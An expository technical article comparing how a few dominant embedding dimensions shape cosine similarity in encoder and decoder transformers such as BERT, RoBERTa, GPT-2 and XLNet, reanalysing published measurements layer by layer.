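# Dominant dimensions in transformer embeddings, and how they differ between encoder and decoder models

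## Embeddings, cosine similarity and the two kinds of transformer

A transformer language model represents a word or longer text as an embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. Search systems compare embeddings to find passages with similar content, and linguists compare them to study what a model has learned about word meaning. In many models, a handful of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in an embedding are so large, or vary so much between texts, that they almost entirely determine the result of the comparison. The positions of these numbers in the vector are called dominant dimensions. They can mislead anyone who uses embedding similarity to judge similarity in meaning, and some researchers remove the directions that dominate an embedding in the hope of making classifiers harder to fool with altered text. A common claim about the two main families of transformer is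 that encoders such as BERT have one dominant dimension and decoders such as GPT-2 have several.

### From text to a running vector

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Google's BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), and OpenAI's GPT-2 has 50,257 (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). The model looks up a stored vector for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The stored vector for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

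A transformer adds context to token vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a self-attention part, which lets a token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward network, which processes each vector separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it consists of the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer's output stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so a large number that enters early can appear in the embeddings of many layers.

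An embedding at a given layer is this running vector at that depth. BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 both have 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, which is why many comparisons of encoders and decoders use this pair.

### Layer normalisation

Running sums can drift to awkward sizes, so transformers rescale them. The usual method goes back to *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a vector v whose numbers have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is

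LayerNorm(v) = γ · (v − μ) / σ + β

The fraction gives the numbers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scale γ and the bias β each contain one learned number per dimension, and they stay the same for every token once training ends. A β of 10 in dimension 300 adds 10 to that dimension for every token in every text.

Normalisation divides every coordinate by the same σ, so a coordinate a hundred times larger than its neighbours stays about a hundred times larger, unless γ shrinks that dimension in particular.

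Designers have put this step in different places. In the original transformer and in BERT, as Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, set out, it comes after each part has added its output ("post-norm"). With f for either self-attention or the feed-forward network:

post-norm: x ← LayerNorm(x + f(x))

pre-norm: x ← x + f(LayerNorm(x))

Radford and colleagues switched to pre-norm in GPT-2 and added one more normalisation at the end of the model. Pre-norm is now the standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025).

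Under post-norm, every embedding that leaves a layer has just been scaled by γ and shifted by β. Under pre-norm, the running vector isn't normalised until the end, so a last-layer GPT-2 embedding read after the final normalisation has had a learned scale and bias applied to it, while embeddings from earlier layers have not. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance of the running vector in models of 1.5 billion parameters over the first 6.3 billion tokens of training. The variance stayed roughly constant with depth under post-norm but grew exponentially under pre-norm, where no normalisation on the main path limits large outputs. Some newer models, including Gemma 2, normalise both the input and the output of each part, and Kim and colleagues found roughly linear growth with that design.

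### Encoders, decoders and XLNet

In an encoder, every token can attend to tokens on both sides of it, while in a decoder a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The names come from the first transformer, a translation system with an encoder and a decoder.

The training task usually follows from the attention pattern. GPT-2 learns to predict each token from the ones before it. That task would be trivial for an encoder, since attention to both sides would let a word indirectly "see itself". Devlin and colleagues therefore selected 15% of BERT's input tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, still introduce encoders through this masking task, with BERT as the most widely used example.

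Devlin and colleagues built base BERT to the same size as the first GPT and described the two architectures as nearly identical apart from attention. GPT-2, however, places normalisation differently from the first GPT. BERT and GPT-2 therefore differ in attention pattern, training task, training text and normalisation, and any of these could cause a difference between their embeddings.

XLNet is also hard to classify as an encoder or a decoder. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained it autoregressively, so it predicts tokens one at a time from those already revealed, as a decoder does, but in a random order. For a four-word sentence and the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the model predicts the third word first, then the first word from the third, the fourth from the third and first, and the second from the other three. The words keep their real positions in the text. Because the prediction order varies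 between examples, the model learns to use context from both sides of each position.

XLNet is close to GPT-2 in its training task and to BERT in its access to context. Xiong and colleagues also count it among the post-norm models, another feature it shares with BERT. According to *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021), XLNet is not, strictly speaking, an autoregressive model. Timkey and van Schijndel nonetheless class both XLNet and GPT-2 as autoregressive in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), the source of the measurements behind the claim about encoders and decoders.

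### How one number can decide a comparison

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two endpoints, √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …), so a smaller value means a closer match.

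In their first two dimensions, the vectors u = (1, 2, 10) and v = (2, −1, 10) are at right angles, and so unrelated, while u and w = (1, 2, 2) are identical.

| Pair | Cosine, first two numbers | Cosine, all three | Distance, first two numbers | Distance, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 0 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| u and w | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 8 |

Adding the third number reverses the ranking on both measures. The unrelated pair, u and v, looks nearly parallel because the number is large in both vectors, and the matching pair moves apart because the number differs between them. A large value shared by both vectors inflates cosine similarity but cancels out of the subtraction in Euclidean distance, so a dimension can distort distance only if its value varies between vectors. The distance between u and v therefore stays the same.

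A real embedding has far more numbers, so a single number has to be larger to dominate the cosine. Suppose that 767 of the 768 numbers in each vector are independent, average zero and have a typical size of 1, and that the remaining number equals c in both vectors. The 767 products mostly cancel, so the cosine is about c² / (767 + c²). It reaches about 0.5 when c is 28 and 0.9 when c is 83.

### Dimensions, directions and principal components

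A dimension is one coordinate of the embedding as the model stores it, such as the 300th number of 768. A direction is any line through the space, and most directions mix many dimensions. The claim about encoders and decoders depends on this distinction.

Rotating the axes of the example by 45 degrees in the plane of the second and third dimensions changes u to about (1, 8.5, 5.7) and v to about (2, 6.4, 7.8). The angle between them doesn't change, so the cosine is still 0.95. The third dimension supplied all of that cosine before the rotation, but now the second supplies about 54% and the third about 44%. The number of dominant dimensions therefore depends on the axes, even when the geometry is the same.

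Elhage and colleagues argue that a transformer has no preferred axes, because one could rotate the residual stream, together with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Their argument leaves out layer normalisation, whose parameters γ and β act on the stored coordinates one at a time. This is at least one reason why particular dimensions could become special in a trained model. Still, if one model has a single dominant dimension and another has three, the second may also have only one dominant direction, lying at an angle to its axes.

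Principal component analysis treats the embeddings of many tokens as a cloud of points. It moves the centre of the cloud to the origin and finds the line along which the points spread out most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the line of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Singular value decomposition is the matrix calculation that finds these lines. Some researchers apply it without centring the cloud, which can change the first component considerably. For example, a dimension that equals 10 for every token has no spread, so it has no effect on a centred analysis, but it may well determine the first component of an uncentred one. The literature uses "principal component" for both results.

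If one dimension is extreme enough, the first principal component will lie almost along it, so removing that component is nearly the same as deleting the dimension. Otherwise, removing a principal component slightly changes many dimensions.

### Why random words look alike

Interest in dominant dimensions grew out of a surprising measurement in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). Ethayarajh ran sentences from text-similarity benchmarks through base BERT, the 12-layer GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model built on recurrent networks, then estimated the average cosine similarity between 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences at each layer. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0, and the similarity of a single random pair would typically be within about 0.04 of 0 in 768 dimensions.

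In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between any two words was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. The average also tended to rise in higher layers of BERT and ELMo, though it was higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. Ethayarajh described the embeddings as lying in a narrow cone, and researchers call this uneven use of the space anisotropy.

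The effect makes raw similarity scores hard to interpret. If random pairs of words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than the average random pair. After Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity between random words, two GPT-2 embeddings from the same sentence were no more similar than two chosen at random.

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the measurement on 500,000 random token pairs from English Wikipedia. They got 0.885 for GPT-2's last layer and 0.640 for the layer before it. The corresponding values for BERT were 0.370 and 0.506. The GPT-2 figure falls short of "almost perfect", but the pattern holds, and all four values are far above the 0.10 to 0.13 they found for GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan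 and colleagues, 2026) studies anisotropy in recent encoders and decoders, and notes that researchers no longer regard it as purely harmful.

The finding is puzzling because GPT-2 predicts text well. Its last-layer embeddings must differ in ways that matter for the next word, yet cosine similarity barely reflects these differences. Timkey and van Schijndel traced the discrepancy to a few "rogue dimensions" that outweigh the rest. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interpreted that work as showing that a single dimension dominates the cosine similarity of random pairs in encoders, whereas the top three dimensions contribute more equally in GPT-2. They hypothesised that other decoders would resemble GPT-2.

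## How the dominance of a dimension is measured

Wang and colleagues base their interpretation of the difference between encoders and decoders on one statistic, the share of the average cosine similarity that each dimension contributes. Other researchers measure dominance by variance or magnitude, and a dimension can score near 100% on one measure and near zero on another.

### Splitting the cosine between dimensions

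The top half of the cosine formula is a sum with one product per dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel divided the whole cosine in the same way. The cosine contribution of dimension i to the similarity of u and v is

CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

and the contributions of all the dimensions add up to the cosine. For the earlier example vectors u = (1, 2, 10) and v = (2, −1, 10), the three contributions are 2/105, −2/105 and 100/105.

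To apply this to a model, Timkey and van Schijndel used the same random Wikipedia pairs as for their mean cosines, drawn from 85,000 tokens of text in sequences of 128. At each layer, they averaged each dimension's contribution over the pairs and divided it by the mean cosine to get that dimension's share. If 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.0013.

A dimension can account for a large share of the mean cosine similarity but add little to it if the mean is small. In XLNet's embedding layer, before any attention, one dimension contributes 30% of the mean cosine, but that mean is only 0.037, so the dimension adds about 0.01 on average to the cosine between two embeddings.

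A little algebra shows what the statistic responds to. The two tokens in a random pair are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages:

mean CCᵢ = (mean of uᵢ / ‖u‖)²

A dimension's contribution therefore depends only on its average value relative to the length of the vector. If its large positive and large negative values cancel out, its contribution is zero.

When every embedding is scaled to length 1, the mean cosine equals the squared length of the average embedding. If the axes are rotated so that one points along this average, that axis accounts for the entire mean cosine, in any model. Three dimensions with large contributions are therefore not evidence of three separate directions.

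### Whether the dimension changes the ranking

A dimension can supply most of the mean cosine without affecting which pairs look most similar. Suppose that one coordinate equals c for every token, and that the other coordinates of each embedding have a combined length of R. If two tokens have a cosine of ρ on the other coordinates alone, their full cosine is

cos = (c² + R²ρ) / (c² + R²)

A large c pushes every cosine towards 1. If R is the same for every token, a pair with a higher ρ still has a higher cosine, so the order of the pairs stays the same, and someone who only wants to rank search results could ignore such a dimension. The order can change if R differs between tokens.

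Timkey and van Schijndel's second test measures how much the top dimensions affect relative similarity. They computed the cosines of the sampled pairs with all dimensions, then again without the k dimensions that contributed most, and squared the correlation between the two lists. An r² near 1 means that the deleted dimensions hardly affected relative similarity, while an r² near 0 means that the hundreds of remaining dimensions explain almost none of the variation in the original cosines. The two tests can give different results. In GPT-2's last layer, the top dimension supplies 76% of the mean cosine, yet r² is 0.82 after its removal.

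A dimension can lower r² without varying much, because a large average amplifies small variations. If two tokens have values c + a and c + b in some dimension, their product is roughly c² + c(a + b), so each deviation is multiplied by c. Suppose vectors of length 1 have one coordinate that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 767 others that average zero and have equal variance. The first coordinate accounts for just over 1% of the total variance, but it changes the cosine by about 0.07 from pair to pair, compared with 0.03 for all the others together. After its removal, r² would be only about 0.13.

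Euclidean distance has no such amplification. Results from BERT's last layer are consistent with this, since removing the top contributor leaves an r² of 0.21 for cosines, while removing the most variable dimension leaves 0.99 for distances.

The r² test can also miss a dimension that averages zero but varies enormously, because it picks the dimensions to delete by their average contribution. Some of the published figures look wrong. The values for k = 3 and k = 5 are identical to three decimals in every layer of all four transformers, though they differ for Word2Vec and GloVe. One column is probably a copy of the other, so it is unclear whether the figures describe removing three dimensions or five. The distance results for RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet likewise repeat the cosine results at every layer, so they are best set aside.

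### A worked example: XLNet's last layer

In XLNet's last layer, one dimension has an average value of 180. The other 767 average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, the expected cosine of a random pair would follow from two sums:

- The products of matching coordinates add up to 180² + 767 × 0.084², or about 32,405.
- The squared length of each vector is 180² + 767 × (0.77² + 0.084²), or about 32,860.

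Dividing the first by the second gives an expected cosine of 0.986. This calculation treats the 0.77 as variation between tokens. If part of it is a fixed difference between dimensions, the expected cosine is closer to 1.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine similarity of 0.884, and the large dimension contributed 0.860 of that, or 97.3%. By the identity above, the average ratio of that coordinate to the vector's length is the square root of 0.860, or 0.927. If the coordinate were always 180, the ratio would be 0.993.

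Mild variation around 180 can't explain the gap. A token with a value of 100 would still have a cosine of about 0.97 with one at 180. Some tokens must have values close to zero or below it, or else unusually large values in their other coordinates. For example, the numbers would fit if 22% of tokens had a value of 20 and the rest about 225. If the exceptional tokens had large negative values, they would need to make up only about 3% of all tokens.

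The published averages don't show which of these is right, but Timkey and van Schijndel report that the rogue dimensions in the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2 have exceptionally high variance. Subtracting the average embedding would remove a constant, yet one to three dimensions still dominated the cosine's variation afterward. In XLNet, r² after removing the top dimension is 0.028. That dimension therefore inflates the cosine and also determines how pairs rank.

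### Measures based on variance

Variance share is the variance of the most variable dimension divided by the total variance of all dimensions. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, called it "rogue-dimension dominance" and computed it for 19 models, using one embedding per sentence. The share was 41% for GPT-2 and 1.5% for BERT.

A model's embeddings can have a high mean cosine even when every dimension has a small share of the variance. In E5-large, an encoder trained for search, random sentences have a mean cosine of 0.70, but the most variable dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance. The vectors share a large common component, and their differences are spread over many dimensions.

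Unlike variance share, the share of variance held by the top principal component doesn't depend on the axes in which the embeddings are stored. It is always at least as large as the variance share. If three dimensions rise and fall together and hold all the variance equally, each has a variance share of 33%, while the top component holds 100%. Comparing the two measures would show whether several dominant dimensions form a single direction.

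Both measures look only at the top of the list. The participation ratio takes in the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along all n principal components:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

The participation ratio gives an effective number of directions. It equals n if the variance is spread evenly across n directions and 1 if a single direction holds all of it. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare eight recent decoders, alongside effective rank, which replaces the squares with an entropy and gives more weight to small components. If one direction holds 90% of the variance and 767 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is 2.7. The paper reported each model's highest value over a range of text lengths, so its results show each model where its variance is least concentrated.

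IsoScore looks more elaborate. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, rotate the embeddings onto their principal components, rescale the list of variances to a standard length, measure its distance from a perfectly even list, and convert that distance to a score between 0 and 1. The steps simplify to

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (n − 1)

so IsoScore is the participation ratio on a different scale. Parupudi lists the two as separate measures, but after division by n the participation ratios differ from the IsoScores by at most 0.002 in all 19 models. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) describes a variant, IsoScore*, that steadies the estimated variances and gives the same result as IsoScore when that adjustment is switched off.

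This scale is poorly suited to counting dominant directions. In 768 dimensions, the score is 0 if one direction holds all the variance and 0.0026 if three directions share it equally. Rudman and colleagues found scores below 0.18 for every model they tested, which confirms strong anisotropy, but a score of 0.17 would still correspond to about 130 effective directions.

Rudman and colleagues also argue that mean cosine doesn't measure isotropy, because isotropy is a property of the variances and mean cosine depends heavily on where the embeddings are centred. They are right under their definition. But the centre affects every cosine score between raw embeddings, so a measure that ignores it leaves out part of the problem when those scores are used for comparison.

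Variance share and the top component's share best predicted trouble in practice in tests by Parupudi, who compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on seven datasets and recorded how far the best alternative beat it for each model. Their correlations with that gain were 0.95 and 0.94, compared with 0.69 for mean cosine and about 0.55 for IsoScore and the participation ratio. GPT-2, an extreme case, raises the correlation for variance share, but it is still 0.91 without that model. The broader measures came closer to the top two when Parupudi correlated ranks instead of raw values.

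### Criteria based on size

Some researchers measure dominance by the size of a dimension's values. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 text fragments through eight decoders and pooled the absolute values of all last-layer dimensions. They call a dimension an outlier if its median value falls in the top 1% of that pool, so it must be extreme for at least half of the inputs. They found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions per model. The number of outliers is a poor guide to their influence on similarity, because the four in OPT-13B are much more extreme on average than the 38 in the Qwen model.

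Massive activations are single values, not whole dimensions. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude of all the values at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations among about 40,000 values for a short sentence. All were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

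Sun and colleagues also applied an older definition, under which a dimension is an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6 at a sufficient share of layers and tokens in more than 90 of 100 texts. Ten dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B met this definition, but none of them had massive activations. A finding about "outliers" under one definition therefore may not hold under another.

The massive-activation criterion can miss a dominant dimension. The XLNet dimension supplies 97% of the mean cosine, and its average value of 180 passes the first threshold. But if the other values are roughly bell-shaped, 180 is only about 350 times their median size, so the dimension would not qualify at its average value.

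A fixed cut-off also hides gradual change, so *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tracks the ratio of the largest value to the median as a continuous quantity.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Does rotation change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine contribution | A value that most tokens share | A dimension that varies widely around zero | Yes |
| r² after removal | Dimensions that decide which pairs look similar | Influential dimensions outside the chosen k | Yes |
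| Variance share | A coordinate that differs greatly between tokens | Large constants, and directions spread over several dimensions | Yes |
| Top principal component (centred) | Spread along any one line | Large constants, and whether the line follows a stored dimension | No |
| Participation ratio, IsoScore | How many directions share the variance | Large constants, and which directions dominate | No |
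| Median in the top 1% | A coordinate that is large for most inputs | Extremes at only a few tokens | Yes |
| Massive-activation criterion | Isolated, extreme values | Moderately large values at every token | Yes |

### How the choice of embeddings changes the result

The first token of a text can make a dimension look dominant by one measure and negligible by another. For example, suppose one dimension equals 3,000 at the first token of every 128-token sequence and 0 at all other tokens, while the other 767 dimensions each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The first dimension holds 99% of the total variance, because variance squares large values. But it contributes less than 0.0001 to the mean cosine, because cosine scales every token's vector to length 1 and only one token in 128 is affected.

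Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the top principal component in GPT-2's middle layer on 9,811 tokens of Wikipedia text. It held 96.7% of the variance, but only 3.9% when they left out the tokens in the first position, which numbered at most 128.

Leaving out position 0 doesn't always solve the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the share from 97% to 3% when the software had put a start-of-text marker before each passage, but only from 98% to 91% when it hadn't. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed above 99% either way. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) locates the relevant token in each model by the size of its values, since it isn't always the first token.

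Pooling, which combines a sentence's token embeddings into one, can dilute an extreme value or drop it. Averaging over tokens would turn a value of 3,000 at the first token into 300 for a ten-token sentence and 100 for a thirty-token one, so the result would partly measure sentence length. Using only the last token's embedding would avoid this. Parupudi averaged over tokens for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 but used the last token for Qwen, Mistral and Pythia, so differences between encoders and newer decoders in that dataset could be partly due to pooling.

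Centring the embeddings, by subtracting their mean, removes any contribution from a constant coordinate. If XLNet's large coordinate were always 180, the top direction would account for about 98.6% of the summed squares before centring, and the coordinate would contribute nothing afterwards. Centring also brings the mean cosine similarity between embeddings close to zero in most cases, however unevenly their variance is spread.

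Centring does little, however, when one token's embedding is far longer than the others. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound for the uncentred case. Let M be the squared length of the first token's embedding and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The first token's direction captures all of M and possibly some of R. The best direction captures at least as much, so its share of the total squared length is at least M / (M + R). If the first token has length 100 and the 127 others have length 1, this bound is 98.7%. Subtracting the average hardly changes the share, because the average contains only 1/128 of the first token's embedding, and GPT-2's figure of 96.7% was calculated after centring.

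Measured dominance depends as much on the layer as on the tokens. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in LLaMA2-7B appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers of their eight decoders, and most of the outlier dimensions there weren't outliers in earlier layers. In Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer decoder, Delisle and Tan measured a top-component share of 93% at layer 12 and 11% at layer 23. In a pre-norm model, "the last layer" can mean the output before or after the final normalisation. In one of Delisle and Tan's 12-layer decoders, the share was 64% before it and 6% after.

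## Encoders and decoders compared layer by layer

The claim that one dimension dominates in encoders while several do in decoders comes from Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements on four models. They concluded that one to five dimensions dominate similarity in every transformer they tested, "regardless of the specific pretraining objective". It was Wang and colleagues who drew the contrast between encoders and decoders, four years later. They described the results as comparisons between sentences, although the original sample consisted of pairs of tokens. The full tables support their reading for BERT and partly for GPT-2, but RoBERTa and XLNet fit it poorly.

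### The 2021 measurements

The table shows four of each model's 12 layers. The shares are fractions of the mean cosine similarity of random pairs. The last column could show the effect of removing either three or five dimensions, because the published figures are the same for both.

| Model | Layer | Three largest shares | Mean cosine | r² without the top dimension | r² without the top three or five |
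|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 0.541, 0.049, 0.024 | 0.154 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| | 6 | 0.792, 0.005, 0.004 | 0.382 | 0.343 | 0.338 |
| | 11 | 0.884, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.506 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| | 12 | 0.686, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.370 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa | 1 | 0.850, 0.081, 0.009 | 0.442 | 0.509 | 0.264 |
| | 6 | 0.745, 0.180, 0.030 | 0.679 | 0.641 | 0.242 |
| | 11 | 0.666, 0.252, 0.031 | 0.696 | 0.591 | 0.319 |
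| | 12 | 0.663, 0.262, 0.020 | 0.745 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.324, 0.163, 0.150 | 0.626 | 0.985 | 0.888 |
| | 6 | 0.351, 0.237, 0.148 | 0.485 | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| | 11 | 0.275, 0.269, 0.265 | 0.640 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| | 12 | 0.763, 0.131, 0.078 | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| XLNet | 1 | 0.085, 0.059, 0.036 | 0.022 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | 6 | 0.908, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.514 | 0.481 | 0.470 |
| | 11 | 0.996, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.981 | 0.124 | 0.150 |
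| | 12 | 0.973, 0.003, 0.002 | 0.884 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

BERT matches the claim closely. From layer 2 onward, one dimension accounts for 67% to 88% of the mean cosine, and no other accounts for more than 0.7%. In layer 11, deleting that dimension leaves an r² of only 0.046, and deleting more dimensions makes no difference.

In GPT-2, layer 11 is the only layer after the embedding layer where three dimensions contribute almost equally to the mean cosine. In layer 8 the top dimension contributes more than twice as much as the next (0.376 against 0.156), and in layer 12 it contributes nearly six times as much. In the last layer, which many people use for embeddings, a single dimension contributes a larger share of the mean cosine in GPT-2 (76%) than in BERT (69%) or RoBERTa (66%).

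Applying the participation ratio to these shares instead of to variances gives an effective number of contributing dimensions. In the last layer, this number is about 1.65 for GPT-2, 2.0 for RoBERTa and 2.1 for BERT. By this measure GPT-2, the decoder, is the most concentrated of the three, though the differences are small and BERT's remaining 31% is spread over hundreds of dimensions.

The r² results support the claim better. In every layer from 1 to 12, deleting GPT-2's top dimension disturbs the similarities less than deleting BERT's or RoBERTa's. GPT-2's r² never falls below 0.819, while RoBERTa's stays between 0.51 and 0.66 and BERT's is below 0.6 from layer 2 onward. So no single dimension controls relative similarity in GPT-2, but a small group does in its later layers. In layer 11, r² is 0.967 when only the top dimension is deleted and 0.352 when the whole group is deleted.

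RoBERTa has two large dimensions, and the gap between them narrows with depth. The top dimension's share of the mean cosine similarity falls from 85% in layer 1 to 66% in layer 12, while the second's rises from 8% to 26%. Both matter for relative similarity. In layer 2, r² is 0.584 after removing the top dimension and 0.141 after removing the top three or five. Although RoBERTa is an encoder, it can be described about equally well as having one dominant dimension or a few that share the role.

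XLNet is harder to reconcile with the claim. Its mean cosine stays at or below 0.051 up to layer 3, so those layers have little similarity to explain. A single dimension then contributes 70% of the mean cosine in layer 5 and 99.6% in layer 11. If XLNet counts as a decoder, as Timkey and van Schijndel's "autoregressive" label suggests, then the clearest case of single-dimension dominance in the dataset is a decoder. If it counts as an encoder because it uses context from both sides, the claim still holds, but its only evidence about decoders comes from GPT-2.

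Wang and colleagues also wrote that encoders suffer more from "representation degeneration", the crowding of embeddings into a narrow region, and cited the dominance of one dimension as evidence. But one dimension can account for a large share of the similarity between embeddings even when they are not crowded together. GPT-2 has a higher mean cosine similarity than BERT in every layer, while RoBERTa's is higher than GPT-2's in layers 2 to 11. In absolute terms, the top dimension's contribution peaks at 0.45 in BERT, 0.68 in GPT-2 and 0.98 in XLNet.

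The 12 layers are also not independent evidence, so BERT's long run of similar rows is closer to one observation than to eleven. Timkey and van Schijndel observed that unusual behaviour tends to stay in the same dimension from layer to layer, carried along in the running vector.

### Three dimensions or one direction?

In layer 11 of GPT-2, three dimensions contribute nearly equal shares of the mean cosine, but these shares may come from a single direction. They correspond to average values of about 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41, ignoring signs, in embeddings scaled to length 1. The average embedding therefore points along a diagonal between the three axes, about 55 degrees from each. An axis along that diagonal would contribute 81% of the mean cosine, close to the 88% from BERT's top dimension in the same layer. On this measure, the models differ mainly in that BERT's dominant direction happens to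 align with one of the coordinates in which its embeddings are stored.

The r² figures hint that the three dimensions also rise and fall together. Suppose that their contributions vary equally from pair to pair, that everything else in the cosine varies independently of them, and that "everything else" holds 0.352 of the variance, as the removal of all three implies. Then deleting one of the three would leave

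- an r² of 0.352 + ⅔ × 0.648 = 0.784 if the three contributions were independent of each other;
- an r² of 0.784² / (0.352 + 4/9 × 0.648) = 0.960 if they moved in lockstep.

The measured value is 0.967. The calculation is rough because it ignores the change in vector length after a deletion and assumes that the 0.352 describes three dimensions, when it may describe five. Alternatively, the top dimension may barely vary, so that deleting it changes little regardless of the other dimensions.

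The Euclidean results rule out that alternative, at least for GPT-2's middle layers. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted dimensions from the distances in order of variance, starting with the most variable. In layer 9, r² is 0.990 without the most variable dimension and 0.002 without the top three or five. If up to five independent dimensions determined the distances, deleting the most variable one would lower r² to about 0.8 or less. The remaining dimensions must therefore hold nearly the same information as the deleted one.

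First tokens are the likely reason. The rogue dimensions in all four models respond strongly to full stops, to the first position in the text, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two first tokens from different texts have an average cosine above 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for tokens elsewhere. Only about 1.6% of the random pairs include a first token, but if several dimensions take extreme values at those tokens, removing any one dimension will still leave those pairs far apart.

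Parupudi also tested sentence embeddings. GPT-2's most variable coordinate holds 41% of the variance, but its top principal component holds most of the variance, so that component must combine several coordinates. The participation ratio is only about 2. When Parupudi plotted each model's embeddings on that model's top two principal components, GPT-2's fell along a line.

So a more careful version of the claim would be that BERT's dominant direction is aligned with one stored dimension, while GPT-2's, before the last layer, is spread across several. This difference matters for deleting coordinates, but much less for removing principal components, the method Wang and colleagues later used to test the claim in Qwen2.5.

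### What else differs between the four models

Comparisons within the set of four suggest that other differences matter at least as much as attention direction.

RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture and its masked-word task, but its developers changed the training text and other details of training. These changes produced a second large dimension and raised the mean cosine in layer 6 from 0.38 to 0.68. Both models are encoders, so attention direction can't explain the difference.

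The training task is no better an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that masked-word prediction makes a model concentrate on nearby words, so that disturbances to the text affect only a few dimensions. But XLNet isn't trained on masked-word prediction, and its top dimension is more dominant than BERT's.

Normalisation placement fits the pattern better than either. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet are post-norm models, so each of their layers ends with a learned scale and bias. In pre-norm GPT-2, only the layer 12 embedding has had a scale and bias applied to it in this way, because the standard Hugging Face version, which Timkey and van Schijndel used, returns it after the final normalisation. Layer 12 is also where GPT-2 changes from three comparable shares to one large one. Every deep layer in the table with a single dominant dimension therefore comes straight after a learned scale and bias,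 and the layers where several dimensions have comparable shares do not.

This hypothesis rests on one pre-norm model, and the competing claim has the same weakness. It doesn't explain RoBERTa's second dimension, and GPT-2's last layer also differs from the others because its output is used to predict the next token. Measuring a pre-norm encoder and a post-norm decoder in the same way would separate the two explanations. The 2021 data include neither, unless XLNet counts as a post-norm decoder, in which case its results favour the normalisation explanation.

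The differences in mean cosine between the models, including GPT-2 and BERT, seem to come from a few coordinates rather than from how the rest of the embedding space is organised. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top five dimensions from each layer, the mean cosine did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of any model, and the four models looked much alike.

### Where in the network the dominance appears

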